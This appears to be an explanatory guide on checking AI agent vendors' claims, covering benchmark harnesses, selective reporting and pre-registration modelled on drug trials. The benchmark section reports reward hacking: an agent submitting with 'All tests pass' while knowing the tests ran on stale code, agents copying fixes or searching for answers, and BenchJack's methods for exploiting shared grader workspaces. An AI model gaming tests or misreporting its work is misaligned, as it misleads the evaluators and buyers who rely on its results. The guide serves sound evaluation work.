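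embedding-shapes then tried a similar task. Over three days, the programmer directed a single agent, OpenAI's Codex, to build a simple browser of 20,000 lines with no outside Rust components (Rust is the language both projects used). It did rely on the operating system to draw text and images. Willison (2026) ran it on his blog and found everything in the right place except for one missing picture.

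This repeat undercuts the impression that such a browser takes hundreds of agents and over a million lines of code. It also shows that agents don't have to produce "slop", as embedding-shapes had called Cursor's code. It doesn't refute the claim that agents can work alone for a week, because a skilled person steered this one throughout.

### How to read the result

A replication may fail because the claim is false or succeed because it is true. The table lists other explanations for either result and ways to check them.

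| Result | Another explanation | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | The vendor has changed the product | Ask for the original version |
| Failure | The tester's set-up is faulty | Have a person do the task in it, or run a task the agent is known to manage |
| Failure | The instructions are weak | Let the vendor write or approve them before the test |
| Success | Someone helped the agent | Read the log, or use an account the vendor can't recognise |
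| Success | The model had memorised the answer | Change the details, or set a task written after its training |
| Success | The task was easier than the original | Compare the two sets of instructions line by line |

Repeating a failed test helps much less than one might expect if the set-up is the problem. Suppose a vendor claims that its agent succeeds 90% of the time, and a tester sees three failures in a row. If the claim is true and each attempt is independent, that should happen only once in 1,000 tests (0.1³). But suppose there is also a 20% chance that the tester has left out a password, in which case every attempt fails. The chance of three failures is then

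0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1³ ≈ 20%

even though the vendor is telling the truth. A single failure would have a 28% chance, so the two extra attempts have hardly strengthened the case. Ten more would not help either. The tester should check the set-up first, for instance by having a person do the task with the same files and passwords, as Brown in effect did with the Upwork job. If that works, the 20% mostly disappears and three failures are strong evidence against the claim. The "hello world" complaint about Anthropic's C compiler is a reminder to look at the error message too, because there the whole problem was a missing folder name.

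Memorised answers are a particular danger with famous demonstrations. If someone gave the Upwork job to Devin today and it succeeded, the result would show almost nothing about Devin in 2024. The model has changed, and the solution has been public for over two years in Brown's video, the customer's own video and many articles. An agent with internet access could look it up.

Weak instructions are harder to rule out as the cause of a failure, because a tester who improves them after each failed attempt is helping the agent. One solution is to let the vendor write the instructions once, before the test, with no changes afterward. If the agent works only with instructions written by the vendor, the buyer should know that before paying.

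### What to publish

A vendor who wants others to be able to judge a demonstration should publish:

- the exact version of the agent and of whatever it made, with commands that outsiders can run
- the full instructions and starting files
- the number of attempts, including the abandoned ones
- the log, with private data removed, and a list of everything people did before, during and after the run
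- the outside components in the finished product
- the faults it already knows about.

A critic should publish the same details of the replication, along with the pass mark and when it was set, every way it differed from the original, and the vendor's reply. Corrections should stay visible, as they do on embedding-shapes' page.

Some of this could become routine for code. Cognition has joined Cursor and others in supporting Agent Trace, an open format for recording which parts of a program an AI wrote and which people wrote. Such a record depends on the honesty of whoever keeps it, and it wouldn't show how many earlier attempts there were. But if the browser had come with one, outsiders could have looked up whether an AI or people repaired the build between 16 and 19 January.

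## Checking the benchmark score a vendor quotes

Most vendors publish far less than that, but many quote a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Devin's 13.86%, for example, was its score on a benchmark called SWE-bench. A score is usually better evidence than a video, because someone has to count the failures as well as the successes. But it also depends on choices that headlines rarely include.

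### From task to score

A benchmark might consist of 100 refund requests. For each one, the tester sets up a copy of a shop with customers, orders and a refund policy. The harness gives the request to the model, carries out the actions the model chooses and sends back the results until the agent stops. A grader then checks the shop's records and marks the attempt as a pass or a fail. The grader may be a program, another language model or a person. The score is the share of requests that passed, and every step can raise or lower it.

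| Step | What can raise the score | What can lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The model saw the answers in training | The instructions omit something the grader expects |
| Harness | The vendor tuned it on these tasks | It throws away information the model needs |
| Environment | The agent can find the answers during the test | The machine is too slow, or a tool is broken |
| Grader | It accepts a refund of the wrong amount | It rejects a correct refund over the wording of a note |
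| Reporting | The vendor quotes its best run | Crashes in the tester's set-up count as failures |

Even a grader that works as designed may check less than a buyer assumes. Programming benchmarks usually run tests to see whether the agent's change fixes the problem. *SWE-Gate* (2026) also gave agents the kind of requirements a code reviewer would impose, and checked those separately. Four models produced 644 changes that passed the usual tests, and 221 of them (34%) broke the additional requirements. A score based on the usual tests alone would be accurate, but it would count those 221 changes as successes, and a company that reviews its code would have sent them back.

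### What to ask about a score

1. **Which model version, and on what setting?** One name can cover several models. ARC Prize's *Results*, the score table of a foundation that runs reasoning tests, has a single row for GPT-6.2, which comes as Astra or Sol. Astra costs four times as much per token, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A vendor could therefore quote a GPT-6.2 score from Astra and sell an agent that runs on Sol.
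2. **Which harness?** The vendor should name it and say whether customers get the same one. The ARC-AGI-3 scores below show how much difference it can make.
3. **How many attempts were there, and which one counted?** Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), in *OWE-Bench*, gave 14 models eight attempts at each of 26 long engineering tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 54.6%, but 68.3% if only its best attempt at each task counted. The higher figure, like pass@k, assumes that someone can recognise the best attempt. It would also cost about $840 per task, because each attempt used about $105 of computing.
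4. **What was the budget?** With an eighth of the full time or less, GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points in the same study, but with the full time it lost by 10. Even a limit that an agent never reaches can matter. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14 points higher on an aircraft design task when Cole and colleagues told it that it had eight hours instead of four, although no run used up its time.
5. **Who ran the test?** A vendor can run a test honestly and still choose the settings that suit its product. If the score appears on an outsider's website, the buyer should check whether the outsider ran the test or copied the vendor's number.
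6. **Were the tasks public?** If they were, the model may have met them in training, or the vendor may have tuned its harness on them. A score on tasks that the vendor has never seen is stronger evidence.
7. **Can outsiders read the logs?** *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes a programming agent that noticed its tests passed only when they used an old, installed copy of the program instead of the code it had just changed. It then submitted its work with the words "All tests pass." Only the log reveals that the agent knew better.

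### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one.

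ARC Prize had already explained the two set-ups in September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can carry forward notes to itself, but it has to select what to write down. The adapted harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses conversations that get too long, a step called compaction.

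The earlier GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on the adapted one. The adapted run used about $19,000 of computing, compared with $26,000 for the standard run, so more computing does not explain the higher score. The score on the standard harness also depended heavily on how much reasoning ARC Prize asked for, falling to 17.5% on the "low" setting, while the score on the adapted harness never fell below 96%.

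OpenAI had argued for its own settings in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI said the official harness at that time discarded the reasoning of its model GPT-5.6 Sol after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The model also lost access to older moves as the game went on. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI gains from a higher score, but its argument is reasonable because ChatGPT and Codex use the same two settings.

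ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard set-up, with no company-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is reasonable too, because if each company tunes its own set-up, nobody can tell how much of a lead comes from the model.

Both of GPT-6.2 Astra's scores are true, but they support different claims. The 100% supports the claim that the model can master these games when it has the memory features OpenAI provides, so it is more relevant to a buyer whose agent uses those features. The 70.3% supports claims about how the model compares with others given the same basic tools. Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on that measure, at 81.2%, according to Faisal. Neither score shows how well a customer service agent built on either model would handle refunds.

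Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate a model's improvement. ARC Prize's table gives GPT-5.6 a score of 7.78% on the standard harness and GPT-6 a score of 99.95% on the adapted one. On the standard harness, GPT-6 scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement in under two months. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens by claiming that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", without naming the harness in that sentence.

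Differences in the task set can cause the same confusion. The Decoder's headline puts GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Claude Opus 5, but it compares results from different games as well as different harnesses. Opus 5 had scored 30.16% on ARC Prize's leaderboard, while Sol's 38.3% came from the public games. On the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the leaderboard. The public games may be easier, so this gap doesn't prove that the model had memorised anything.

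Critics can also overstate the harness's role. The 99.9% score required both the newer model and the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is right that the harness accounts for the gap between 62.7% and 99.9%, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 38.3% with much the same harness features, on games that were probably no harder.

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached that score with the company's own open-source harness. This tells a buyer which model and harness were used and who ran the test. The buyer would also want to know which games the test included, how many attempts the agent made, and whether the developers had adjusted the harness after watching it play those games. Because the harness is open source, an outsider could also run it on games that Strands hasn't seen.

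### High scores without doing the work

Some benchmarks have flaws that let an agent earn marks without doing the tasks, a behaviour researchers call reward hacking. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) introduced BenchJack, an automated tool that looks for these flaws before anyone runs a real test. The researchers ran it on ten popular agent benchmarks with more than 8,600 tasks in total, covering programming, websites, office computers and command lines.

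BenchJack directs a coding agent through three stages. The agent first works out how the benchmark runs and scores its tasks. It then searches for eight kinds of flaw that the researchers had found in past incidents. Finally, it builds a method for getting the highest possible score without solving any of the tasks, and runs it to see whether it works. The method has to start the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions available to an agent taking the test. Without this rule, the tool could have edited the scores directly, which would not show that the benchmark itself was flawed.

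BenchJack found 219 flaws across ten benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. On the tenth, AgentBench, its method worked on fewer than 90% of tasks. In the two most important kinds of flaw, the agent shared a workspace with the grader, or the grader relied on reports that the agent could alter. In other benchmarks, the agent could reach the answers or pass a grader that checked too little. Most flaws affected either a single task or the entire benchmark, so the number of flaws matters less than whether any one of them affects the entire benchmark.

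The researchers then had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. Nearly every repair blocked the original exploit, but when BenchJack tried again, it found new ways around most of them. After one round, only AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro had lost more than half of their exploitable tasks. After up to three rounds, fewer than 10% of the tasks in each of these four were exploitable, and BenchJack could no longer exploit any in WebArena or OSWorld. These four already kept the agent and grader fairly well separated. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable because their weakness was in their basic design.

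"Could no longer exploit any" means that this tool failed to find an exploit, and another tool or a stronger model might find one. Given the repairs, a buyer can ask which version of the benchmark the vendor used and whether the grader ran somewhere the agent couldn't reach.

Benchmarks can also give wrong scores when the agent isn't exploiting anything. In their 2025 Agentic Benchmark Checklist, Zhu and colleagues ask benchmark designers to show two things. Task validity means that an agent needs the ability in question to solve the task, and outcome validity means that a pass shows the agent solved it. Wang, Li and colleagues report that manual checks against this list found scores inflated by as much as 100%, or double the correct figure. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38%. In some of those tasks the airline should refuse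 the request, so leaving the records unchanged counted as success.

### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix real problems from open-source software projects. In 2024, OpenAI helped produce SWE-bench Verified, a screened set of 500 of these tasks. In 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set and advised other developers to do the same.

It gave two reasons. OpenAI audited a sample of tasks that its models often failed and found flawed tests in more than half. Most of these tests rejected correct solutions, for example by requiring a detail that the task description never mentioned. (Wang, Li and colleagues instead describe tests that incorrect solutions could pass.) The share of flawed tests in the full set is probably lower, because OpenAI deliberately sampled tasks that models struggled with.

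The other reason was that leading models could reproduce the original fixes for some tasks, evidently because the fixes were in their training data. The first fault lowers scores and the second raises them, but a buyer can't assume that they cancel out. A buyer can reasonably conclude from a high score on SWE-bench Verified today that an agent can program competently, but a three-point lead isn't a good reason to choose one product over another.

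OpenAI suggested SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for the time being. BenchJack got a near-perfect score on that one too before the repairs.

### Whether the agent used the flaw

Wang, Li and colleagues built their exploits on purpose, so their results show that a benchmark can be exploited, but not that any vendor's agent exploited it. Showing that a benchmark is exploitable provides only a small part of the evidence a journalist would need to call a vendor's score fake.

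Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, set out what a checker has to show: that the benchmark made a shortcut available, that the agent used it, and that the grader gave the agent credit as a result. Suppose the correct refunds are in a file that the refund agent could open. The agent's score is sound if it never opens the file, and may still be sound if it opens the file but ignores the contents. To determine whether the score is sound, the checker needs the log, the finished work and the grader's record.

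Measuring how much a shortcut raised a score requires rerunning the benchmark without the shortcut. For example, the makers of IQuest-Coder-V1 reported 81.4% on SWE-bench, but according to Wang, Li and colleagues, the model got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the project's saved history. Counting all of those answers as failures would lower the score to about 61%, which is probably too low because the model might have solved some of the problems without copying. The copying also doesn't show that the model's makers knew about it.

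Shao and colleagues used a language model to examine 2,385 logs from 15 benchmarks. They found evidence of shortcuts and reward hacking in 67% of the logs from one benchmark, Frontier Science, but their definition is broad and includes behaviour that breaks no rule. In one example, an agent was asked for an efficient way to sort numbers and received full marks for submitting a design that experts had already published. The agent had done nothing dishonest, but its score was poor evidence that it could invent such a design.

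Attempts to cheat are much rarer in some tests. Cole and colleagues looked for deliberate exploits and found them in 38 of 2,912 runs (1.3%). None of the attempts to tamper with the grader raised a score, because the grader ran separately with its own clean copy of the checking code. This percentage and the earlier one come from different benchmarks and use different definitions, so neither can be treated as typical of vendors' scores.

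### Picking the best version

A vendor can also inflate its score without exploiting a flaw, by testing several versions in private and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. Companies could withhold scores they didn't like, and Meta tested 27 private versions there before releasing its Llama 4 models.

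Testing many versions is a normal part of development, but every score includes some luck, and the version with the highest score tends to have had more than its share. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions of an agent, and chance shifts each score with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best score will be about 4 points too high. The company can correct for this by choosing a version first and then testing it once more on new tasks. A buyer can ask how many versions the vendor tested and whether the published score comes from a test run before or after it chose one.

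### Familiar tasks and new ones

An agent may do well on a benchmark because its developers improved it until it passed those particular tasks. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) shows how far this can go. The researchers asked coding agents to build other agents from written descriptions, including one that translates scientific documents. For the jobs that started from nothing, the coding agents had two example cases to practise on. The researchers then tested the finished agents on six hidden cases.

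In 11 of the 50 attempts at these jobs, the finished product scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples, but those 11 averaged only 9.9 on the hidden cases. One of them had the details of the two examples written directly into its code. A buyer would face roughly the same problem if a vendor built a refund agent around the two complaints in its own advertisement.

The hidden cases were designed to cover parts of the description that the examples left out, so some drop was to be expected. A drop is harder to explain in another part of the study, where the coding agents tried to improve an existing agent and the practice and hidden cases came from the same pool. The versions the agents chose gained 13.1 points on the practice cases but only 1.8 on the hidden ones.

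The study also shows that a single run can be misleading. In repeated attempts under the same conditions, one model built tutoring software that scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. A vendor who published only the 90.5 would be reporting a real result, but buyers would not see how widely the scores varied.

Across the tasks where Cole and colleagues could measure the difference, agents scored 18 points lower on hidden cases than on those they could practise on. The drop was much smaller, about 3 points at most, on five tasks where the two kinds of case were very similar. The drop can also change how products rank. Gemini 4 Argon lost 35 points, and would have ranked fifth instead of eighth if only the visible cases had counted. A buyer should therefore ask how similar the benchmark's tasks are to the buyer's own, and which benchmark tasks the vendor could see while building the agent.

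### Independent testers

Outside testers avoid some of these problems because they choose the settings and have no competing product. But they run different tests, and somebody has to pay them. The best known include ARC Prize, Epoch AI, the company Artificial Analysis, and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard at Princeton University.

| Tester | What it runs itself | Main source of money | What a buyer should check |
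|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize | Its own puzzles and games, on a standard harness and sometimes an adapted one | Donations | Which harness produced the score |
| Epoch AI | Its own mathematics benchmark and a selection of other tests | Grants, plus some commissioned work | Whether Epoch AI ran the test, and whether a vendor had seen the problems |
| Artificial Analysis | Its own tests and other people's, combined into an index | Subscriptions and private testing for companies | Which tests in the index resemble the buyer's work |
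| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Other people's agent benchmarks, through one shared system | Research grants | Whether it has tested the current version of the agent |

The Princeton leaderboard is the most useful of these for checking how an agent got its score, because its researchers publish logs. Their 2025 paper covered 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. When they read the logs, they found agents searching the internet for the benchmark instead of solving the task.

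Artificial Analysis also reports cost per task, which can change a buyer's decision. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index at about 15% of the cost. But an index combines many abilities, so two models with the same overall score may differ in how well they handle refunds.

Testing on this scale is expensive. ARC Prize lists costs that add up to about $358,500 for its 12 runs of GPT-6 Astra, on two harnesses and six settings. A tester can still report honest results if the model's maker lets it use the model for free, but it should disclose the arrangement.

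OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's original FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many people learned this only after OpenAI had announced a record score on the benchmark. The access gave outsiders a reason to put more weight on questions that Epoch AI had held back, though it did not show that OpenAI had trained its models on the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI quoted a 98% score on the hardest part of FrontierMath when it launched GPT-6 Astra. A reader of that announcement should ask who ran the test and which of the problems OpenAI had been able to see.

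## What drug trials require of a claim, and what carries over to agents

Drug companies, like agent vendors, have reasons to run several tests, publish the best one and decide afterwards what counted as success. Regulators and medical researchers have spent decades building safeguards against this, and a buyer can use many of them to test an agent.

### From a new pill to an approved drug

Suppose a company claims that its new pill relieves depression. It first registers its trial on a dated list, so it can't later pretend that a failed trial never took place. It also writes a protocol that fixes how it will run the trial and analyse the results. The protocol names a primary outcome, the one measure by which the company will judge the trial, such as the average change in patients' scores on a depression scale after eight weeks.

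Choosing the outcome measure before the trial matters because some measures can improve by luck. Under the usual statistical threshold, a useless pill has about a 5% chance of appearing to make a difference on any one measure. If the company tracks ten unrelated measures, the chance that at least one shows a difference is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Some patients then take the pill, while a control group takes a placebo, a dummy pill that looks the same. Many people with depression feel better after eight weeks anyway, and without a control group the company could credit the pill with their recovery. A computer assigns patients to the two groups at random, so that doctors can't give the pill to those most likely to improve. The trial is also blind, meaning neither the patients nor their assessors know who is taking what. Otherwise hope could affect the patients' answers, and expectations could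 affect the assessors' scores.

In the United States, the company sends its results and raw data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose statisticians do their own analysis. After approval, regulators keep collecting reports of side effects, because a trial can easily miss rare ones. A side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 has about a 26% chance of appearing at least once in a trial of 3,000 patients.

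| Safeguard | What it prevents | Equivalent for a refund agent | How well it transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Hiding failed trials | A dated list of every test, made before the test starts | Easily |
| Fixed protocol and primary outcome | Choosing the measure after seeing the results | "Right amount, right customer, no repeat contact within a week" | Easily |
| Control group | Taking credit for changes that would have happened anyway | Staff handle similar requests over the same period | Well, but it costs staff time |
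| Random assignment | Giving the product the easy cases | A computer sends each request to the agent or to staff | Easily for single requests, with difficulty for whole departments |
| Blinding | Letting expectations affect the result | Graders don't know who handled each request | Often for graders, rarely for users |
| The regulator's own analysis | Flattering calculations | An outsider recalculates the result from logs and payment records | Only if someone shares the records |
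| Monitoring after approval | Missing rare or late harm | The shop keeps counting wrong refunds after launch | Well, if somebody does the counting |

### The missing antidepressant trials

The best-known evidence that these safeguards matter comes from *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008). The study compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, with the journal articles on the same trials. The FDA had judged 38 of them, or 51%, positive. Only 51 of the trials could be found in the journals, where 48 of those 51, or 94%, appeared positive.

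| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| All | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

Most of the gap comes from the 22 unpublished trials, which are like the takes that a vendor films and never posts. The other 11 are harder for a reader to detect. In each, the drug showed no significant benefit on the planned primary outcome, but the paper presented a better result as if it were the main one. Nine of these papers left out the planned result.

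Selective publication made the drugs look about 32% more effective than they did in the FDA's data. The drugs still beat the placebo on average in that data, so the published results exaggerated a real benefit. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had withheld papers or the journals had rejected them.

Even a paper that reports its results accurately can have a misleading summary. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* covers 105 antidepressant trials, including the same 74. It identifies 15 papers that reported negative results as negative, but five of them still concluded in the abstract that the treatment worked. A checker should likewise compare a vendor's headline claim with the vendor's own table of results.

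Selective reporting extends beyond antidepressants. *Reporting bias in medical research* found examples involving 40 medical conditions and around 50 treatments, although a collection of examples can't show how common the practice is.

### Whether registration helps

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, reviewed 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing them, and none of the earlier ones.

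In 12 of the 25 later trials, a heart-related measure other than the primary outcome improved significantly. If the researchers could have chosen their primary outcome afterwards, almost half of these trials might have looked like successes, close to the earlier 57%.

This makes registration a plausible but unproven cause of the fall. The later trials were all registered, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the difference. Kaplan and Irvin found that about the same share of trials used a placebo before and after 2000 (60% and 64%), which counts against the idea that later drugs were tested against stronger treatments. They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving new treatments less room to help. The institute had also become more closely involved in designing and running the trials.

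The reporting of antidepressant trials shows some sign of progress too. In an update with the same title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer drugs. The journals reported 7 of the 15 negative trials (47%) in line with the FDA's verdict, compared with 11% for the older drugs, and exaggerated the drugs' effect by half as much. But 15 trials is a small number, and eight of them were still missing or misreported.

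Registering a trial also doesn't guarantee that anyone will see the result. According to *Update on the clinical trial landscape*, only 36% of completed trials from 2007 posted results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American public register, and the share was between 8.7% and 24.5% for earlier years. Some of the missing results may have appeared in journals. An agent vendor that registers a test should therefore promise to publish the result by a specific date.

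### Switched outcomes

A promise to use a particular measure needs checking too. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. They compared each paper with its protocol or, if the protocol was unavailable, its registry entry. Researchers sometimes have good reasons to change a plan, so the team counted a change as correct if the paper disclosed it.

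Even by this generous standard, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) needed a correction. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 outcomes that weren't in the plans and weren't labeled as new. Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether the changes misled doctors in any particular case, so the 87% measures poor reporting, not wrong conclusions.

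The researchers wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter, although all five journals officially supported the reporting rules. Each trial had taken between one and seven hours to check. A buyer who agrees on a primary outcome with a vendor would do well to assign someone to compare the final report with the plan.

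Goldacre and colleagues also added two measures to their own study after it had begun, and said so in the paper. A vendor can change its measures too, if it discloses the change. For example, it would be acceptable to write, "We planned to count refunds, but the payment system failed in the second week, so we counted approvals."

### Registering a test of an agent

Pre-registration means publishing the plan of a test, including its measure of success, before seeing any results. For a refund agent, one page would be enough to state the agent's version, the source and number of requests, the primary outcome, the pass mark, what counts as an intervention, and a date for publishing the result.

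AI researchers have proposed preregistration for their own experiments. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) lists questions to answer before starting a study of language software. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) offers a short template for work on predictive models. A vendor could use the same kind of form.

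A vendor can try whatever it likes while developing an agent and then register one test of the finished version. Development involves constant trial and error, so any plan registered for it would be out of date within days, but that problem doesn't apply to the final test.

Publishing the tasks in advance would let the vendor prepare for them. The tester can avoid this by keeping the tasks private and publishing a hash, a short code calculated from the file that contains them. Changing a single word in the file would produce a different code, so the tester can later release the tasks and show that they are the original ones.

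Secret rehearsals are a more serious problem. A drug company can hardly run a large trial unnoticed, because it needs patients, doctors and hospitals. A software vendor could run a test fifty times over a weekend, adjust the agent until it passed, and then register the test as though it were new. Registration would make the result look more trustworthy than it was. The best protection is to register the plan before the tasks exist. If the test uses next month's refund requests, the vendor can't rehearse on them, because customers haven't written them yet.

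### Blind grading

People who grade an agent's work may be harsher or kinder if they know that software did it. To prevent this, a tester can mix the agent's replies with replies from staff, remove names and times, put everything in the same format, and give the replies to graders who handled none of the requests. Afterwards, the tester can ask the graders to guess which replies came from the agent. If half the replies are the agent's and the graders guess right about half the time, the blinding probably worked.

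Graders can sometimes recognize an agent by its style, since it may write three polite paragraphs where an employee writes one line. They can then judge the payment records instead, which leave little room for opinion because they show whether the right amount reached the right customer. Blinding is more important for work such as reports and computer code, whose quality is partly a matter of taste. The Answer.AI team that tried Devin, for example, knew whose work it was grading.

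People who use an agent nearly always know they are using it. No placebo exists for a coding assistant, so users' hopes and annoyance will influence their opinion of it.

### What users believe about their own gains

Vendors like to quote satisfied customers on how much time an agent saved them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that shows how wrong such estimates can be. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had sixteen experienced programmers list 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

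The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. The researchers would have reported a substantial time saving if they had relied on interviews alone.

The slowdown itself is out of date. It came from a few people working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial later that year and reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026). Programmers who returned from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. The range of uncertainty around each estimate included a small slowdown.

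METR thought even these figures probably understated the benefit. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and these were presumably the tasks AI would have helped with most. A control group therefore becomes harder to recruit as a product becomes more useful.

The first trial's lesson about testimonials still holds, because it depends on the difference between what people believed and what was measured, not on how good the tools were. A buyer should ask for results from timed work, with a comparison, before relying on a customer's estimate.

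A refund agent is easier to test than a programmer's assistant, because programmers can refuse to take part in a trial. A computer can send half of the refund requests to staff at random, and those customers get the service they would have had without the agent. The shop must keep enough staff to handle these requests until the trial ends, which is awkward if it bought the agent to employ fewer people.

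### Simulated patients and real ones

Two medical studies from 2026 show how much the meaning of a good result depends on the choice of test. In October, Microsoft AI announced the results of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), and the journal *Science* published them the same day. As Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains, the system works in steps, much as a doctor does. It decides what to ask the patient, orders tests, considers the results and orders more tests if needed.

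The patients were simulations built from written cases. On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system found the expected diagnosis 83% of the time, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Doctors found it 36% of the time when they could consult textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

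Microsoft was right to include a control group, give the doctors the same kind of task, and add ordinary cases to the rare ones. But the choice of control group can easily make a product look better. The system was nearly four times as accurate as doctors without references, but only 2.3 times as accurate as doctors who could look things up. Neither comparison included teams of specialists, who might well see such puzzling cases in a hospital.

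The result is strong evidence that the system can diagnose a well-described case. It doesn't show whether patients would be better off, because a simulated patient can't get better or be harmed by an unnecessary test. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which real patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' assessments.

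In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, a computer randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or by radiologists with help from AI. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The AI was an aid to radiologists, not an agent, but the trial's design would suit an agent just as well.

Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. But the primary outcome was the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings, including those that screening had missed. These were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This outcome was a demanding choice, because a screening programme can raise its detection figures by finding tumours that would never have caused harm.

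The trial would support a vendor's claim that "AI catches more cancers," and it gives good reason to think AI did not make screening worse. It doesn't establish that AI reduced the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings, and a single trial in one country can't show that every AI product would do as well.

Vendors can test customer service agents in the same two ways. Running a refund agent on written cases in a simulated shop is quick and harms nobody, but only a trial with real customers can show whether they come back angry a week later.

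### Products that change every month

A pill has the same ingredients throughout a trial, but an agent can change. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a buyer who began a six-month trial in September would have been testing an outdated model before the trial was half over. A vendor can also change an agent's harness without changing the model's name.

Drug regulators don't require a company that makes a generic copy of a drug to repeat the original trials if it can show that the body absorbs the same ingredient in the same way. There is no equivalent exemption for agents, because nobody can examine a new version and establish that it will behave like the old one. An update that improves an agent's writing could also make it worse at reading refund policies.

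The FDA's approach to medical software is more useful here. Under guidance finalised in December 2024, the maker of an AI-based medical device can describe in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again each time. A buyer could put a similar plan in a contract, requiring every new version to pass a test on a fixed set of past refund requests before it handles real ones.

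This is weaker than a new trial because the vendor may gradually tune the agent to those requests. The buyer can reduce the problem by replacing some of them every month and continuing to send a small, random share of live requests to staff. The requests sent to staff also serve as a continuing control group, so the buyer can tell whether a bad month was caused by the update or by a surge of unusual complaints.

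### Watching after the launch

Waymo's crash record is the closest thing to drug safety monitoring for an autonomous system. In November 2026, *Fortune* reported on the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

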